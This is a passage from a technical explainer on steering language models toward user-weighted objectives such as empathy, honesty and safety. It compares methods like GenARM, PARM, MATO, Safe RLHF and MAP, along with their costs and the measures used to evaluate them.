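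The rule is approximate because, like multi-objective decoding, it ignores how closely the two models' probabilities match over the rest of the reply. It can also make the text more predictable, because the reward model starts as an ordinary language model and probably keeps some of that model's tendency to favor common wording. If the reward model were a copy of the frozen model with no further training, the rule at strength 1 would change the probabilities of two candidate words from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31, without making the reply more honest.

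In Xu and colleagues' tests, steering with GenARM did about as well as training with DPO. On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply 48% of the time and the DPO-trained model's 45% of the time. ARGS won only 24% of its comparisons with DPO. The replies were short, at most 128 tokens. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 70-billion-parameter model and closed more than 70% of the performance gap between that model and its DPO-trained version.

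### Adding the user's weights

For several objectives, GenARM trains one reward model per objective and uses the weights as exponents:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_k \pi_r^{(k)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,w_k/\beta}$$

Suppose a second reward model, for empathy, gives "will" 0.7 and "may" 0.3, because a promise sounds more comforting. At β = 1, the weights then have this effect:

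| Weight on honesty | Weight on empathy | Probability of "will" | Probability of "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.73 |

As in any weighted sum, the reward models need similar scales. When Xu and colleagues balanced helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca-7B, they let the exponent for harmlessness go up to 5 and the one for helpfulness only up to 1. A product that shows users percentages would need to convert them into such exponents. With exponents in these ranges, GenARM had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and one comparable to that of multi-objective RLHF, which needs a training run for every weight vector.

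In one example from the GenARM paper, a user asks how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggests using the president's profile photo and a fake-tweet service, while one trained only for harmlessness refuses. GenARM, with equal exponents for the two rewards, advises against impersonation and suggests a parody account.

### PARM: one reward model for every weight vector

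GenARM trains each of its reward models on one objective's labels, so none of them learns to balance objectives. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the user's weights as input. According to *UniARM* (2026), which proposes a later model of the same kind, PARM combines parts of one reward model's parameters instead of combining separate reward models as GenARM does.

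PARM puts the weights into an adapter. It places a small square matrix between the adapter's usual two, B and A, and splits the correction in two:

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2\,W_2(w)\,A_2\big)$$

The first part is the same for all users and holds what the objectives have in common. In the second part, a linear layer turns the user's weights into the 16 entries of W₂, a 4 × 4 matrix. W₂ is therefore a weighted average of learned 4 × 4 matrices, one per objective. The adapter works much like LambdaMix's mixture of adapters, except that all the objectives share the large outer matrices.

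Sharing the outer matrices saves many parameters. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, they hold 65,536 numbers, and each extra objective adds only 16, whereas GenARM would need another 65,536. The design is also more flexible than Panacea's adapter, which gives each objective a single column and row. In PARM, any of the four columns of B₂ can combine with any of the four rows of A₂, which makes 16 possible pieces. This lets the correction change in more ways as the weights change, but it adds nothing at one fixed weight vector, because W₂ could be absorbed into B₂.

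Each training step draws a random weight vector, builds the adapter for it, and computes GenARM's loss on a batch of preference pairs for each objective. It then updates the adapter to reduce the weighted sum of these losses.

This is loss weighting, so it undercounts strong preferences. MODPO was designed to avoid this flaw, and GenARM also avoids it because it combines rewards instead of losses.

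PARM nevertheless did better in Lin and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column of the table shows the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of a model's scores, averaged over the weight settings. It can rise if the scores improve overall, even if the model doesn't respond to the weights.

| Main model | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
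| Alpaca-7B | Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Alpaca-7B | Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca-7B | PARM | **113.4** | **2.59** |
| Alpaca-65B | Multi-objective decoding, 7B specialists | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| Alpaca-65B | PARM | **121.7** | **3.46** |

Some of PARM's lead may come from how Lin and colleagues ran GenARM. They used the weights directly as exponents, so the exponent for harmlessness never exceeded 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had allowed an exponent of 5. GenARM's settings clustered in one part of the front, as one would expect if one reward model had too little influence relative to the other.

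The PARM ablation is better evidence for the adapter because it changes only the adapter's design. With Panacea's adapter in place of PARM's, hypervolume on Alpaca-7B was 101.8 and the mean inner product was 1.62. Using all the capacity for the weight-dependent part gave 104.4 and 2.38, still below the scores with PARM's usual split.

With three objectives, the gap between PARM and GenARM was much wider. When a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided Llama 2 7B Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM.

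The replies themselves are less convincing. When a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM lists methods if all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses if it is all on harmlessness. At equal weights, it first accepts the request, offering steps "to reduce the risk of getting caught for insurance fraud," but then recommends accurate claims with valid documentation. Token-by-token steering is prone to this kind of mismatch because the model can't revise what it has already written.

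### ProSocialAlign: five attributes

ProSocialAlign applies PARM's design to empathy, sensitivity, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness, using preference labels from Banerjee and colleagues' three scorers. Before steering the main model, the researchers fine-tune a copy of it on harmful answers and subtract the largest resulting parameter changes from the original, to make it less likely to write harmful text.

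The reward model has the same adapter as PARM, with a shared part and a weight-dependent part. Its linear layer now turns five weights into the 16 entries of W₂. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw five weights from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Build the adapter for those weights.
3. For each attribute, take a batch of preference pairs and compute the loss and its gradient.
4. Where two attributes' gradients conflict, remove the conflicting part by gradient projection.
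5. Combine the projected gradients according to the weights and update the adapter.

Step 4 is the main change from PARM, and it partly counteracts the user's weights. The projection depends on a gradient's direction, not its size, so an attribute with 1% of the weight removes as much from a conflicting gradient as one with 60%. If a user cares almost only about empathy, truthfulness can still block any update that would make the reward model less truthful. Many developers would like that result, but the user couldn't tell from the weights that it happens.

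When a user sends a message, the system builds the adapter for that user's weights, which affect only the reward model. For every token, it runs the edited main model and the reward model. It multiplies the main model's probability for each possible next token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β, then draws the next token from the result.

### ProSocialAlign's results

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts, including their own 1,400-prompt ProsocialBench. They report mean inner products, calculated with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. The table compares the full system with two alternatives. One, "Prompting", gives the unmodified model the weights in its prompt. The other, a simpler variant of the system, skips gradient projection and combines the attributes' gradients along their three main directions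 of variation (principal components).

| Prompts | Llama 3, prompting | Llama 3, simpler variant | Llama 3, full system | Mistral, prompting | Mistral, simpler variant | Mistral, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 0.670 | 0.667 | **0.763** | 0.511 | **0.638** | 0.597 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.717 | 0.735 | **0.815** | 0.627 | 0.687 | **0.715** |
| NicheHazardQA | 0.701 | 0.639 | **0.782** | 0.586 | **0.688** | 0.681 |
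| HarmEval | 0.670 | 0.648 | **0.763** | 0.567 | **0.709** | 0.643 |
| ProsocialBench | 0.693 | 0.682 | **0.829** | 0.625 | 0.703 | **0.724** |

The full system beat prompting in every comparison, for example by 0.829 to 0.693 on ProsocialBench with Llama 3. But with Mistral, the simpler variant scored higher than the full system on three of the five sets, although the paper's text lists the full system's Mistral score on HEx-PHI as the best.

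Some of the Llama 3 figures are probably wrong. Five of the seven methods Banerjee and colleagues list have the same score on HEx-PHI as on HarmEval to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two sets of prompts. Their appendix gives separate HarmEval averages of 0.778 for the full system and 0.679 for prompting, so someone seems to have copied the HEx-PHI figures into the HarmEval column. The full system's lead over prompting is almost the same with the appendix figures.

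A more important error is in the ProsocialBench results, where the simpler variant's average is reported as 0.682 but its scores for the seven prompt categories average 0.772. If the category scores are right, the full system's lead over this variant shrinks from 0.147 to 0.057. Banerjee and colleagues do not appear to have published a corrected version.

It is also unclear which part of the system helps. A version that trains the reward model by PARM's method and guides the unedited main model scored below prompting on all five sets with both models, so guidance from a reward model can make replies worse than a plain instruction would. On ProsocialBench with Llama 3, this version scored 0.644 and the harm-reduction step alone scored 0.658, also below prompting. The full system adds both gradient projection and harm reduction to the PARM-style version, so comparing the two can't separate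 the effects of these additions.

The tests provide little evidence of how the system responds to different weights. Each category of prompt had one fixed set of weights. Truthfulness had the largest or joint-largest weight in every category, and empathy never had more than 20%, so a system that ignored the weights and wrote careful, fairly kind replies could have scored well.

Human raters preferred the full system's reply on 87 of 100 ProsocialBench prompts, the PARM-style version's on 10, and the prompted model's on 3. Some of this preference may reflect the thoroughness of the full system's replies. For example, when asked how to intimidate an ex-spouse into accepting unfavourable child support terms, the full system rejects intimidation and lists ten alternatives, such as mediation and legal advice, while the prompted model writes one paragraph.

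Banerjee and colleagues describe safety in their system as a hard constraint that applies before the weights, but in practice it only lowers the rate of harmful replies. With Mistral, 31% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests still succeeded, down from 50% with prompting. On ProsocialBench the rate fell from 19% to 8%. With Llama 3 it was close to zero for both. General ability hardly changed. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 68.4% to 68.3%.

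### MATO: rewards from prompts

GenARM, PARM and ProSocialAlign all need preference labels for each objective, so a user can't ask for a quality that the developer hasn't prepared. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, avoid reward models altogether by having the frozen model supply the rewards. The user describes each objective in a sentence and gives it a weight. The reward for a token is how much more likely the description makes it:

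$$\hat r_k(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where c_k is the description of objective k. Suppose "may" has a probability of 0.4 without a description and 0.8 when the prompt asks for honesty. With β = 1, its honesty reward is log 2, or 0.69. The reward for "will", which falls from 0.6 to 0.2, is −1.10.

MATO then adjusts the weights as the reply develops, so that no objective falls far behind. It adds up each objective's token rewards so far, calls the total R̂_k, and computes

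$$w_k^{*}\;\propto\;w_k\,\exp\!\big(-\hat R_k/\tau\big)$$

scaled so that the new weights sum to 1. An objective with a low total gets more weight. The constant τ determines how far the weights can move, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1.

This rule can override the user. Suppose a user asks for 80% empathy and 20% honesty, and the reply so far has a total of 2 for empathy and 0 for honesty. The weight on empathy for the next token is then 35%, because the rule corrects the very imbalance the user asked for. Totals also tend to grow with length, so the correction can get stronger as the reply gets longer. Luo and colleagues tried an average that gives recent tokens more influence. On 100 questions, it raised the average rating from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5. A larger τ would also keep the weights closer to the user's choice.

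With the adjusted weights, MATO multiplies together the probabilities from the separate descriptions and those from a prompt that lists all the descriptions and weights:

$$\pi'(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},\text{all})\;\prod_k\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)^{\,w_k^{*}}$$

Finally, it optimizes this distribution in 80 small steps before choosing the token. Each step moves the probabilities further from those of the unprompted model, with a penalty for straying from π′. The steps change only the next token's probabilities, not the model's parameters.

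In the two-word example, suppose the model gives "will" and "may" probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) with the honesty description, (0.7, 0.3) with the empathy description, and (0.5, 0.5) with the combined prompt, and that the adjusted weights are equal. Merging raises the probability of "may" to 0.57, from 0.40 without any description. The 80 steps, at Luo and colleagues' settings, then raise it to about 0.71. Merging roughly doubles the odds of "may" over "will", and the steps nearly double them again.

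In an ablation on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the weight adjustment and the steps each raised the average rating. It was 2.99 with both, 2.88 without the weight adjustment, 2.83 without the steps and 2.73 without either.

MATO works only as well as the model interprets the descriptions. Luo and colleagues checked the prompt-based rewards against ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rewards put a reply's objectives in the same order as the ratings 66% to 72% of the time, with better agreement for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than for the smallest one. The researchers did not compare the rewards with human ratings. Honesty poses a further problem because prompting for it makes cautious words more likely but gives the model no new facts.

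### Cost per token

Steering a frozen model shifts much of the computation from training to use. The table converts the published timings to seconds per token. Hardware differs between the three papers, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Method | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one objective | GenARM | 0.057 |
| Xu and colleagues, one objective | ARGS | 0.060 |
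| Xu and colleagues, one objective | Transfer-Q | 1.020 |
| Lin and colleagues, three objectives | PARM | 0.076 |
| Lin and colleagues, three objectives | GenARM | 0.095 |
| Lin and colleagues, three objectives | Multi-objective decoding, small specialists | 0.115 |
| Luo and colleagues, two objectives | Rewards-in-Context | 0.05 |
| Luo and colleagues, two objectives | Multi-objective decoding | 0.12 |
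| Luo and colleagues, two objectives | MATO | 0.16 |

With three objectives, PARM took only about 20% less time than GenARM, although Lin and colleagues describe it as k times faster with k objectives. The main model takes most of the time, and PARM saves time only on the reward models. The timings imply that each small reward model adds about 0.009 seconds per token. At that rate, GenARM would take about 0.16 seconds per token with ten objectives, while PARM would stay near 0.076. The saving would be larger with bigger reward models. ProSocialAlign's reward model for Mistral is as large as the main model, so using it roughly doubles the computation per token.

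MATO runs the full model one extra time for every objective. Doing these runs one after another takes 0.24 seconds per token with four objectives and 0.56 with ten. Doing them in parallel cuts this to 0.12–0.15 seconds, but the server still does the extra computation and can handle fewer users at once.

MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply takes 48 seconds, compared with 15 for Rewards-in-Context. Luo and colleagues spent 3.4 hours training the Rewards-in-Context model. If training and writing use the same hardware, MATO's extra writing time exceeds the training time after about 370 replies. A busy service with a fixed set of objectives would therefore do better to train a model. MATO makes more sense when users invent their own objectives, and PARM when the main model is too large to train.

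These methods all need the probabilities of every possible next token, so none of them works on a model whose interface returns only finished text. If a method uses a separate reward model, that model must also split text into the same tokens as the model it guides.

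## Where the weights come from and which ones users may set

Steering methods require someone to supply a weight vector. Few people could say whether they want 30% or 40% empathy, and some might choose weights that a developer would not want to honour.

### From ratings to weights

One way to get weights is to use a questionnaire. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Participants rated the importance of five qualities in therapy: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for autonomy. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them, but the average ratings for all five qualities fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

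Dividing each average rating by the sum of the averages gives weights between 0.193 and 0.207. Training a model with these weights would give the five qualities nearly equal importance. If the developer instead used the share of people in the same survey who put each quality first, empathy would get a weight of 0.627 and the other four would share the remaining 0.373.

Ratings are similar because a participant can give empathy a 5 without lowering the rating for autonomy, whereas a weight sets how much of one objective to give up for another. Participants also never see the reward scores that their weights will multiply.

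Beikzadeh and colleagues themselves added safety to the five qualities as a non-negotiable requirement, so the survey can't show how much empathy participants would give up for safety.

### Asking people to choose

Choosing between replies forces a trade-off. Suppose a user reads the three replies from the job-loss example and picks C, which is fairly warm and makes no promises. If the choice reflects a weighted sum, C must beat both A and B:

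$$0.35\,w_{\text{emp}} > 0.15\,w_{\text{safe}}+0.10\,w_{\text{hon}},\qquad 0.15\,w_{\text{safe}}+0.30\,w_{\text{hon}} > 0.25\,w_{\text{emp}}$$

These two conditions rule out about three quarters of all possible weight vectors. More choices would narrow the range further.

People don't choose consistently, so a developer would estimate the weights from many choices. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing one reply over another as σ(Σ v_k Δr_k), where Δr_k is the difference in their scores on objective k. Fitting the coefficients v_k is ordinary logistic regression, and if none is negative, dividing each by their sum gives the weights. Unlike weights from a questionnaire, these are on the reward models' scales. But the user has to read many replies, and may choose some for qualities that no reward model measures, such as length.

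### Predicting weights from the prompt

Preference Orchestrator doesn't ask the user at all. Liu and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that people struggle to choose weights for a given prompt, such as a request for advice on a sensitive political topic. A small network reads the prompt and predicts the weights. It learns from existing preference data, using the reward scores of the preferred reply y⁺ to set a target:

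$$w_k^{*}=\frac{\exp\big(r_k(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r_j(x,y^+)/\tau\big)}$$

The reasoning is that people preferred this reply, so its scores should reflect the right balance for the prompt. The target also depends on τ, which the developer chooses. If annotators preferred reply C, the target would be about 51% safety, 19% empathy and 31% honesty at τ = 0.1, and about 35%, 32% and 33% at τ = 1.

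The rule treats a high score as a sign of importance. A pancake recipe probably scores high on safety because almost any recipe would, so safety gets a large weight on a prompt where it makes no difference. The target also depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every empathy score leaves all comparisons between replies unchanged, but at τ = 1 it raises the empathy target for C from 32% to 56%.

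The predicted weights still helped in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model won 63.5% of comparisons with a reference model when trained with predicted weights and 44.2% when trained with equal weights. The equal-weight model was a weak baseline, however, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 48.5%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 47.3% with predicted weights and 41.4% with equal weights. Both benchmarks measure general quality, not whether individual users got the balance they wanted.

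Liu and colleagues also prove that fixed weights fall further short the more they differ from the ideal weights for each prompt. The proof assumes that each prompt has one ideal weight vector, but two people who send the same message about losing a job may want different replies, and the network would predict the same weights for both. Its predictions make more sense as defaults, which Liu and colleagues let users replace with their own weights. The defaults could give empathy little weight on trivia questions and more on messages from people in distress.

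Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train the weight network and the language model together. Each round has four steps:

1. The network predicts weights for a prompt, and a small added layer feeds them into the model's internal state just before the output layer.
2. The model writes replies, and the method keeps the highest-scoring fraction.
3. With the weight network frozen, supervised training makes the kept replies more likely.
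4. With the language model frozen, the weight network learns to make those replies more likely too, and to match a reference vector calculated from their scores with Preference Orchestrator's formula.

The weights guide the model's replies and also adapt to them. Xu and colleagues argue that a reply that misses its target still contains a valid trade-off the model can learn from. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, they report better benchmark results than earlier methods.

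The weights could come to reflect the model's habits instead of users' preferences. If the method kept reply B, the reference vector at τ = 0.1 would put 95% of the weight on empathy and less than 1% on honesty. The network would then learn to favor replies like B, whether or not any user wanted them.

### ChatGPT's style settings

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users some control over its style in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can choose more, less or the default for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, more warmth makes ChatGPT sound more sincere and kind, while less warmth makes its tone neutral without changing the length or completeness of its responses.

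OpenAI illustrates the setting with replies to a request for job-interview tips. The warm reply begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The neutral reply also mentions researching the company and confirming logistics, so the advice changes along with the tone even in the company's own example.

Each of these settings has three positions, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they aren't a weight vector. A user can ask for more of everything without saying what they would accept less of. None of the settings controls safety or honesty. Users can also pick a personality, such as Professional, Candid or Cynical, and OpenAI says this doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Saved memories and instructions can override the chosen style.

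OpenAI's help pages don't explain how the warmth setting works. It might add a sentence to the prompt, or OpenAI might have trained the model with a separate reward for warmth. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the options likely extend custom instructions, the standing requests that users write for ChatGPT. The help pages also don't give accuracy or safety results for each setting, so outsiders can't tell whether choosing more warmth leads to more factual errors, as prompting models to be warm often did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

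OpenAI has disclosed more about Nerdy, a personality it retired in March 2026. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that Nerdy had both a system prompt and its own reward in training. The reward tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Although OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions of these creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

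Rewarding a model under one setting can therefore affect users who chose another. The same could happen in a model conditioned on user-set weights. Training it at 100% empathy might make it less honest for someone who asks for 100% honesty, so a developer would have to test for this.

### Setting safety or honesty to zero

Setting an objective's weight to zero can lower its score, because the other rewards may favor replies that do worse on it. With all the weight on empathy, reply B ranks first in the job-loss example. Its safety score is 0.60, compared with an average of 0.75 across the three replies, and its honesty score is 0.40, compared with an average of 0.63.

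A developer could reserve 30% of the weight for safety and let the user divide the rest. A request for 80% empathy and 20% honesty would then become 30% safety, 56% empathy and 14% honesty. The reserved weight doesn't guarantee a minimum safety score, and B still has the highest weighted score, at 0.74 against 0.69 for C and 0.55 for A.

Two replies scored from 0 to 1 on safety and empathy illustrate the difference. One has a safety score of 0.80, and the other is less safe but scores 0.50 higher on empathy. If safety has weight w and empathy has weight 1 − w, the warmer reply wins unless its safety score is lower by more than 0.50(1 − w)/w. The table shows how low its safety score can be before it loses.

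| Weight on safety | Lowest safety score, weights alone | Lowest safety score, with a minimum of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

At equal weights, the extra empathy can make up for a 0.50 loss of safety. The minimum keeps safety from falling below 0.70, whatever weights the user sets. A 90% weight on safety gives slightly more protection in this example, but it leaves the user almost no control over empathy. Banerjee and colleagues point out more generally that weighted sums can't enforce a strict priority for safety.

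### How Safe RLHF enforces its limit

To keep average harm below the limit, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable strength λ:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

J_R is the average helpfulness reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a safety margin, so the limit is J_C ≤ 0. Training alternates between updating the model's parameters θ and updating λ. λ rises when J_C is above zero, which makes harm count for more, and falls when J_C is below zero, though λ itself never goes below zero. In a simple version that adds 0.1 × J_C to λ at each step, a J_C of 2 would raise λ from 1 to 1.2.

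At any given λ, the model maximizes a weighted sum in which safety has λ/(1 + λ) of the weight, which is 50% when λ is 1 and 80% when λ is 4. Safe RLHF therefore still uses weights, but the developer sets a limit and training derives the weights from it.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts from their own attempts to provoke harmful replies. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The adjustable penalty also balanced the two objectives better than a fixed one.

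Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited only the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee more. Nineteen replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 15 would pass because their average is −0.2.

The trained model might not meet even the average limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* warns that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the model will meet the limit, and proposes a version whose limit holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The 2026 paper's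 own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost to a frozen model.

### Minimums that users set

The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette, or MAP, lets users set a minimum for every objective. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, ask for a minimum average score c_k on each objective and look for the policy closest to the starting model that meets them all:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r_k]\ge c_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

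The solution is π ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ λ_k r_k), which has the same form as the best policy for a weighted sum, with λ_k = w_k/β. The minimums therefore determine both the weights and the strength of the KL penalty. To find them, MAP maximizes

$$g(\lambda)=-\log Z(\lambda)+\sum_k\lambda_k c_k,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

where Z(λ) is the average of exp(Σ λ_k r_k) over the starting model's replies. Wang and colleagues estimate it from 2,000 sampled replies, so a developer can find the weights before training anything.

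Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, and a user wants average empathy of at least 0.70 and average honesty of at least 0.60. The policy closest to the starting model that meets both minimums writes A 12.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C 50%. The λ values can be calculated from the minimums, so the user doesn't have to guess them. They are 5.56 for empathy and 5.59 for honesty, which is equivalent to roughly equal weights and a β of about 0.09.

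Average safety is 0.71, so also requiring at least 0.70 for safety would change nothing. If the user asked for at least 0.80 on empathy and 0.60 on honesty, no mixture of the three replies would meet both minimums. The calculation would not converge, and MAP would suggest different minimums. With a weighted sum, the user would get no warning that the targets were out of reach.

Users don't need to know the reward scales either, because they can set minimums as percentiles of the original model's scores. Choosing the 80th percentile for honesty sets the minimum average honesty score at a level that only a fifth of the original replies exceeded. Wang and colleagues also show why guessing the weights is hard. When they tried random weights on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, only some improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding humour as a third objective narrowed the range of weights that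 improved all three.

MAP's minimums, like Safe RLHF's limit, apply to averages. In the example, the model still writes B more than a third of the time, even though B's honesty score is only 0.40.

### Safety first, then the rest

Lexicographic ordering ranks replies by safety and uses other objectives only to break ties. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue for this kind of priority in high-stakes conversations, where even a slight loss of safety may be unacceptable. They put harmlessness or honesty first and helpfulness second.

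If the ordering is taken literally, a reply with a safety score of 0.90 beats one with 0.89, no matter how cold or useless the higher-scoring reply is. Ties almost never occur with finely graded scores, so the lower-priority objectives have practically no influence, and A would always win in the job-loss example.

A threshold makes the rule more practical. If every reply with a safety score of at least 0.70 counts as safe enough, A and C both pass, and C wins because it scores higher on empathy. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) tests a simple version as a baseline for labelling preference pairs. The baseline labels the more helpful reply as preferred if both are harmless, and the less harmful one otherwise.

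In Huang and colleagues' method, the model writes several replies, scores them and produces an improved reply. The method discards unreliable scores, then builds preference pairs in lexicographic order and trains the model on them. Pairs with a larger difference in total score count for more.

That last step works against the ordering. Suppose one reply scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 and 7. The ordering ranks the first reply higher, but both total 13, so the pair has no effect on training. The method therefore makes no use of some of the pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict most directly.

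The results also suggest that few people want a strict ordering. On WildGuard, a set of safety prompts, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness from 8.22 to 8.85 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 6.09 to 6.22. Supervised fine-tuning scored 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness. A strict ordering with harmlessness first would rank the fine-tuned model higher, even though it is much less helpful. Huang and colleagues present their own model as better, and most users would probably agree.

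### User control and developer limits

The case for user control starts with people wanting different things. More than a third of the people in the therapy survey did not put empathy first. Wang and colleagues note that the desired balance also varies between ethnic groups and industries, and changes over time. A developer who fixes the weights makes the choice for everyone. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* defends customization on similar grounds, and says that users' versions of ChatGPT may differ greatly in their responses by design. A scientist might want a lab assistant, while someone caring for an elderly relative might want a supportive tone.

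The case for limits is strongest where other people bear the harm, as when a user sets safety to zero to get help with fraud. Users can also harm themselves, and someone in a crisis may ask for comfort at the expense of safety or truth. Beikzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI estimate that a million people a week discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT. They want safety to be a hard constraint, but the training method they use, MODPO, only gives it a weight.

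Setting a minimum score also has a drawback, because it enforces the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgements. If the harmlessness model scores refusals of innocent questions above answers, as one of Lee and colleagues' models did, a sufficiently helpful answer can still get the higher total score when harmlessness is only weighted, but a minimum might force a refusal. A developer therefore needs a more accurate safety scorer to set a minimum than to set a weight.

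OpenAI's settings suggest a reasonable compromise, in which users choose the style and the company controls the safety rules. In a model with user-set weights, the developer could set a minimum safety weight and let users choose a higher one. Users could then divide the remaining weight among objectives that mainly affect their own experience, such as warmth, humour and detail.

Honesty is harder to assign because it covers both accuracy and bluntness. A user who turns honesty down may only want bad news delivered gently. The developer could set a minimum for factual accuracy and give users a separate weight for bluntness, so that a request for tact doesn't produce false reassurance.

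## How steering is measured, and results against other models

A model can have a high hypervolume without following the user's weights, so researchers also use other measures. They usually compute these from a sweep, in which they run the model at a series of weight vectors, often eleven in steps of 10%, and average its scores over the same test prompts each time. Below, J_k(w) is the average score on objective k when the model receives weight vector w.

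### Four measures and what they miss

The mean inner product is the weighted sum averaged over the N weight vectors in the sweep:

$$\text{mean inner product}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\sum_k w_k\,J_k(w)$$

Researchers report the weighted sum for the worst-served preference, which is the weight vector with the lowest such sum in the sweep. An objective's span is the difference between its highest and lowest average scores. A reversal is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its average score falls. Eleven settings give ten steps, so two objectives have 20 chances for a reversal in total.

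Suppose model X always writes reply C from the job-loss example, so it averages 0.75 on safety and 0.65 on empathy at every weight setting. Model Y picks whichever of replies A, B and C has the highest weighted sum, but writes it less well, which lowers its score on both objectives by 0.15.

| Measure | X, ignores the weights | Y, follows the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inner product | **0.70** | 0.66 |
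| Worst-served preference | **0.65** | 0.57 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | **0.49** | 0.38 |
| Reversals | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Safety span | 0 | **0.30** |
| Empathy span | 0 | **0.60** |

Only the spans show that Y responds to the user's weights. X has no reversals because its scores never change. X's higher mean inner product is still meaningful because X does better in most of the eleven settings, though Y does better for users who put at least 80% of the weight on empathy.

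The mean inner product is insensitive to steering for a simple reason. In this kind of sweep each weight averages 0.5, and the measure splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\big(\bar J_1+\bar J_2\big)\;+\;\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_1,J_1)+\mathrm{Cov}(w_2,J_2)\big]$$

The first part measures the general level of the scores, and the second measures the effect of steering. Raising both scores by 1 point at every setting adds 1 to the mean inner product. If a score rises in a straight line with its weight, its covariance with that weight is a tenth of its span, so widening both spans by 1 point around the same averages adds only 0.2.

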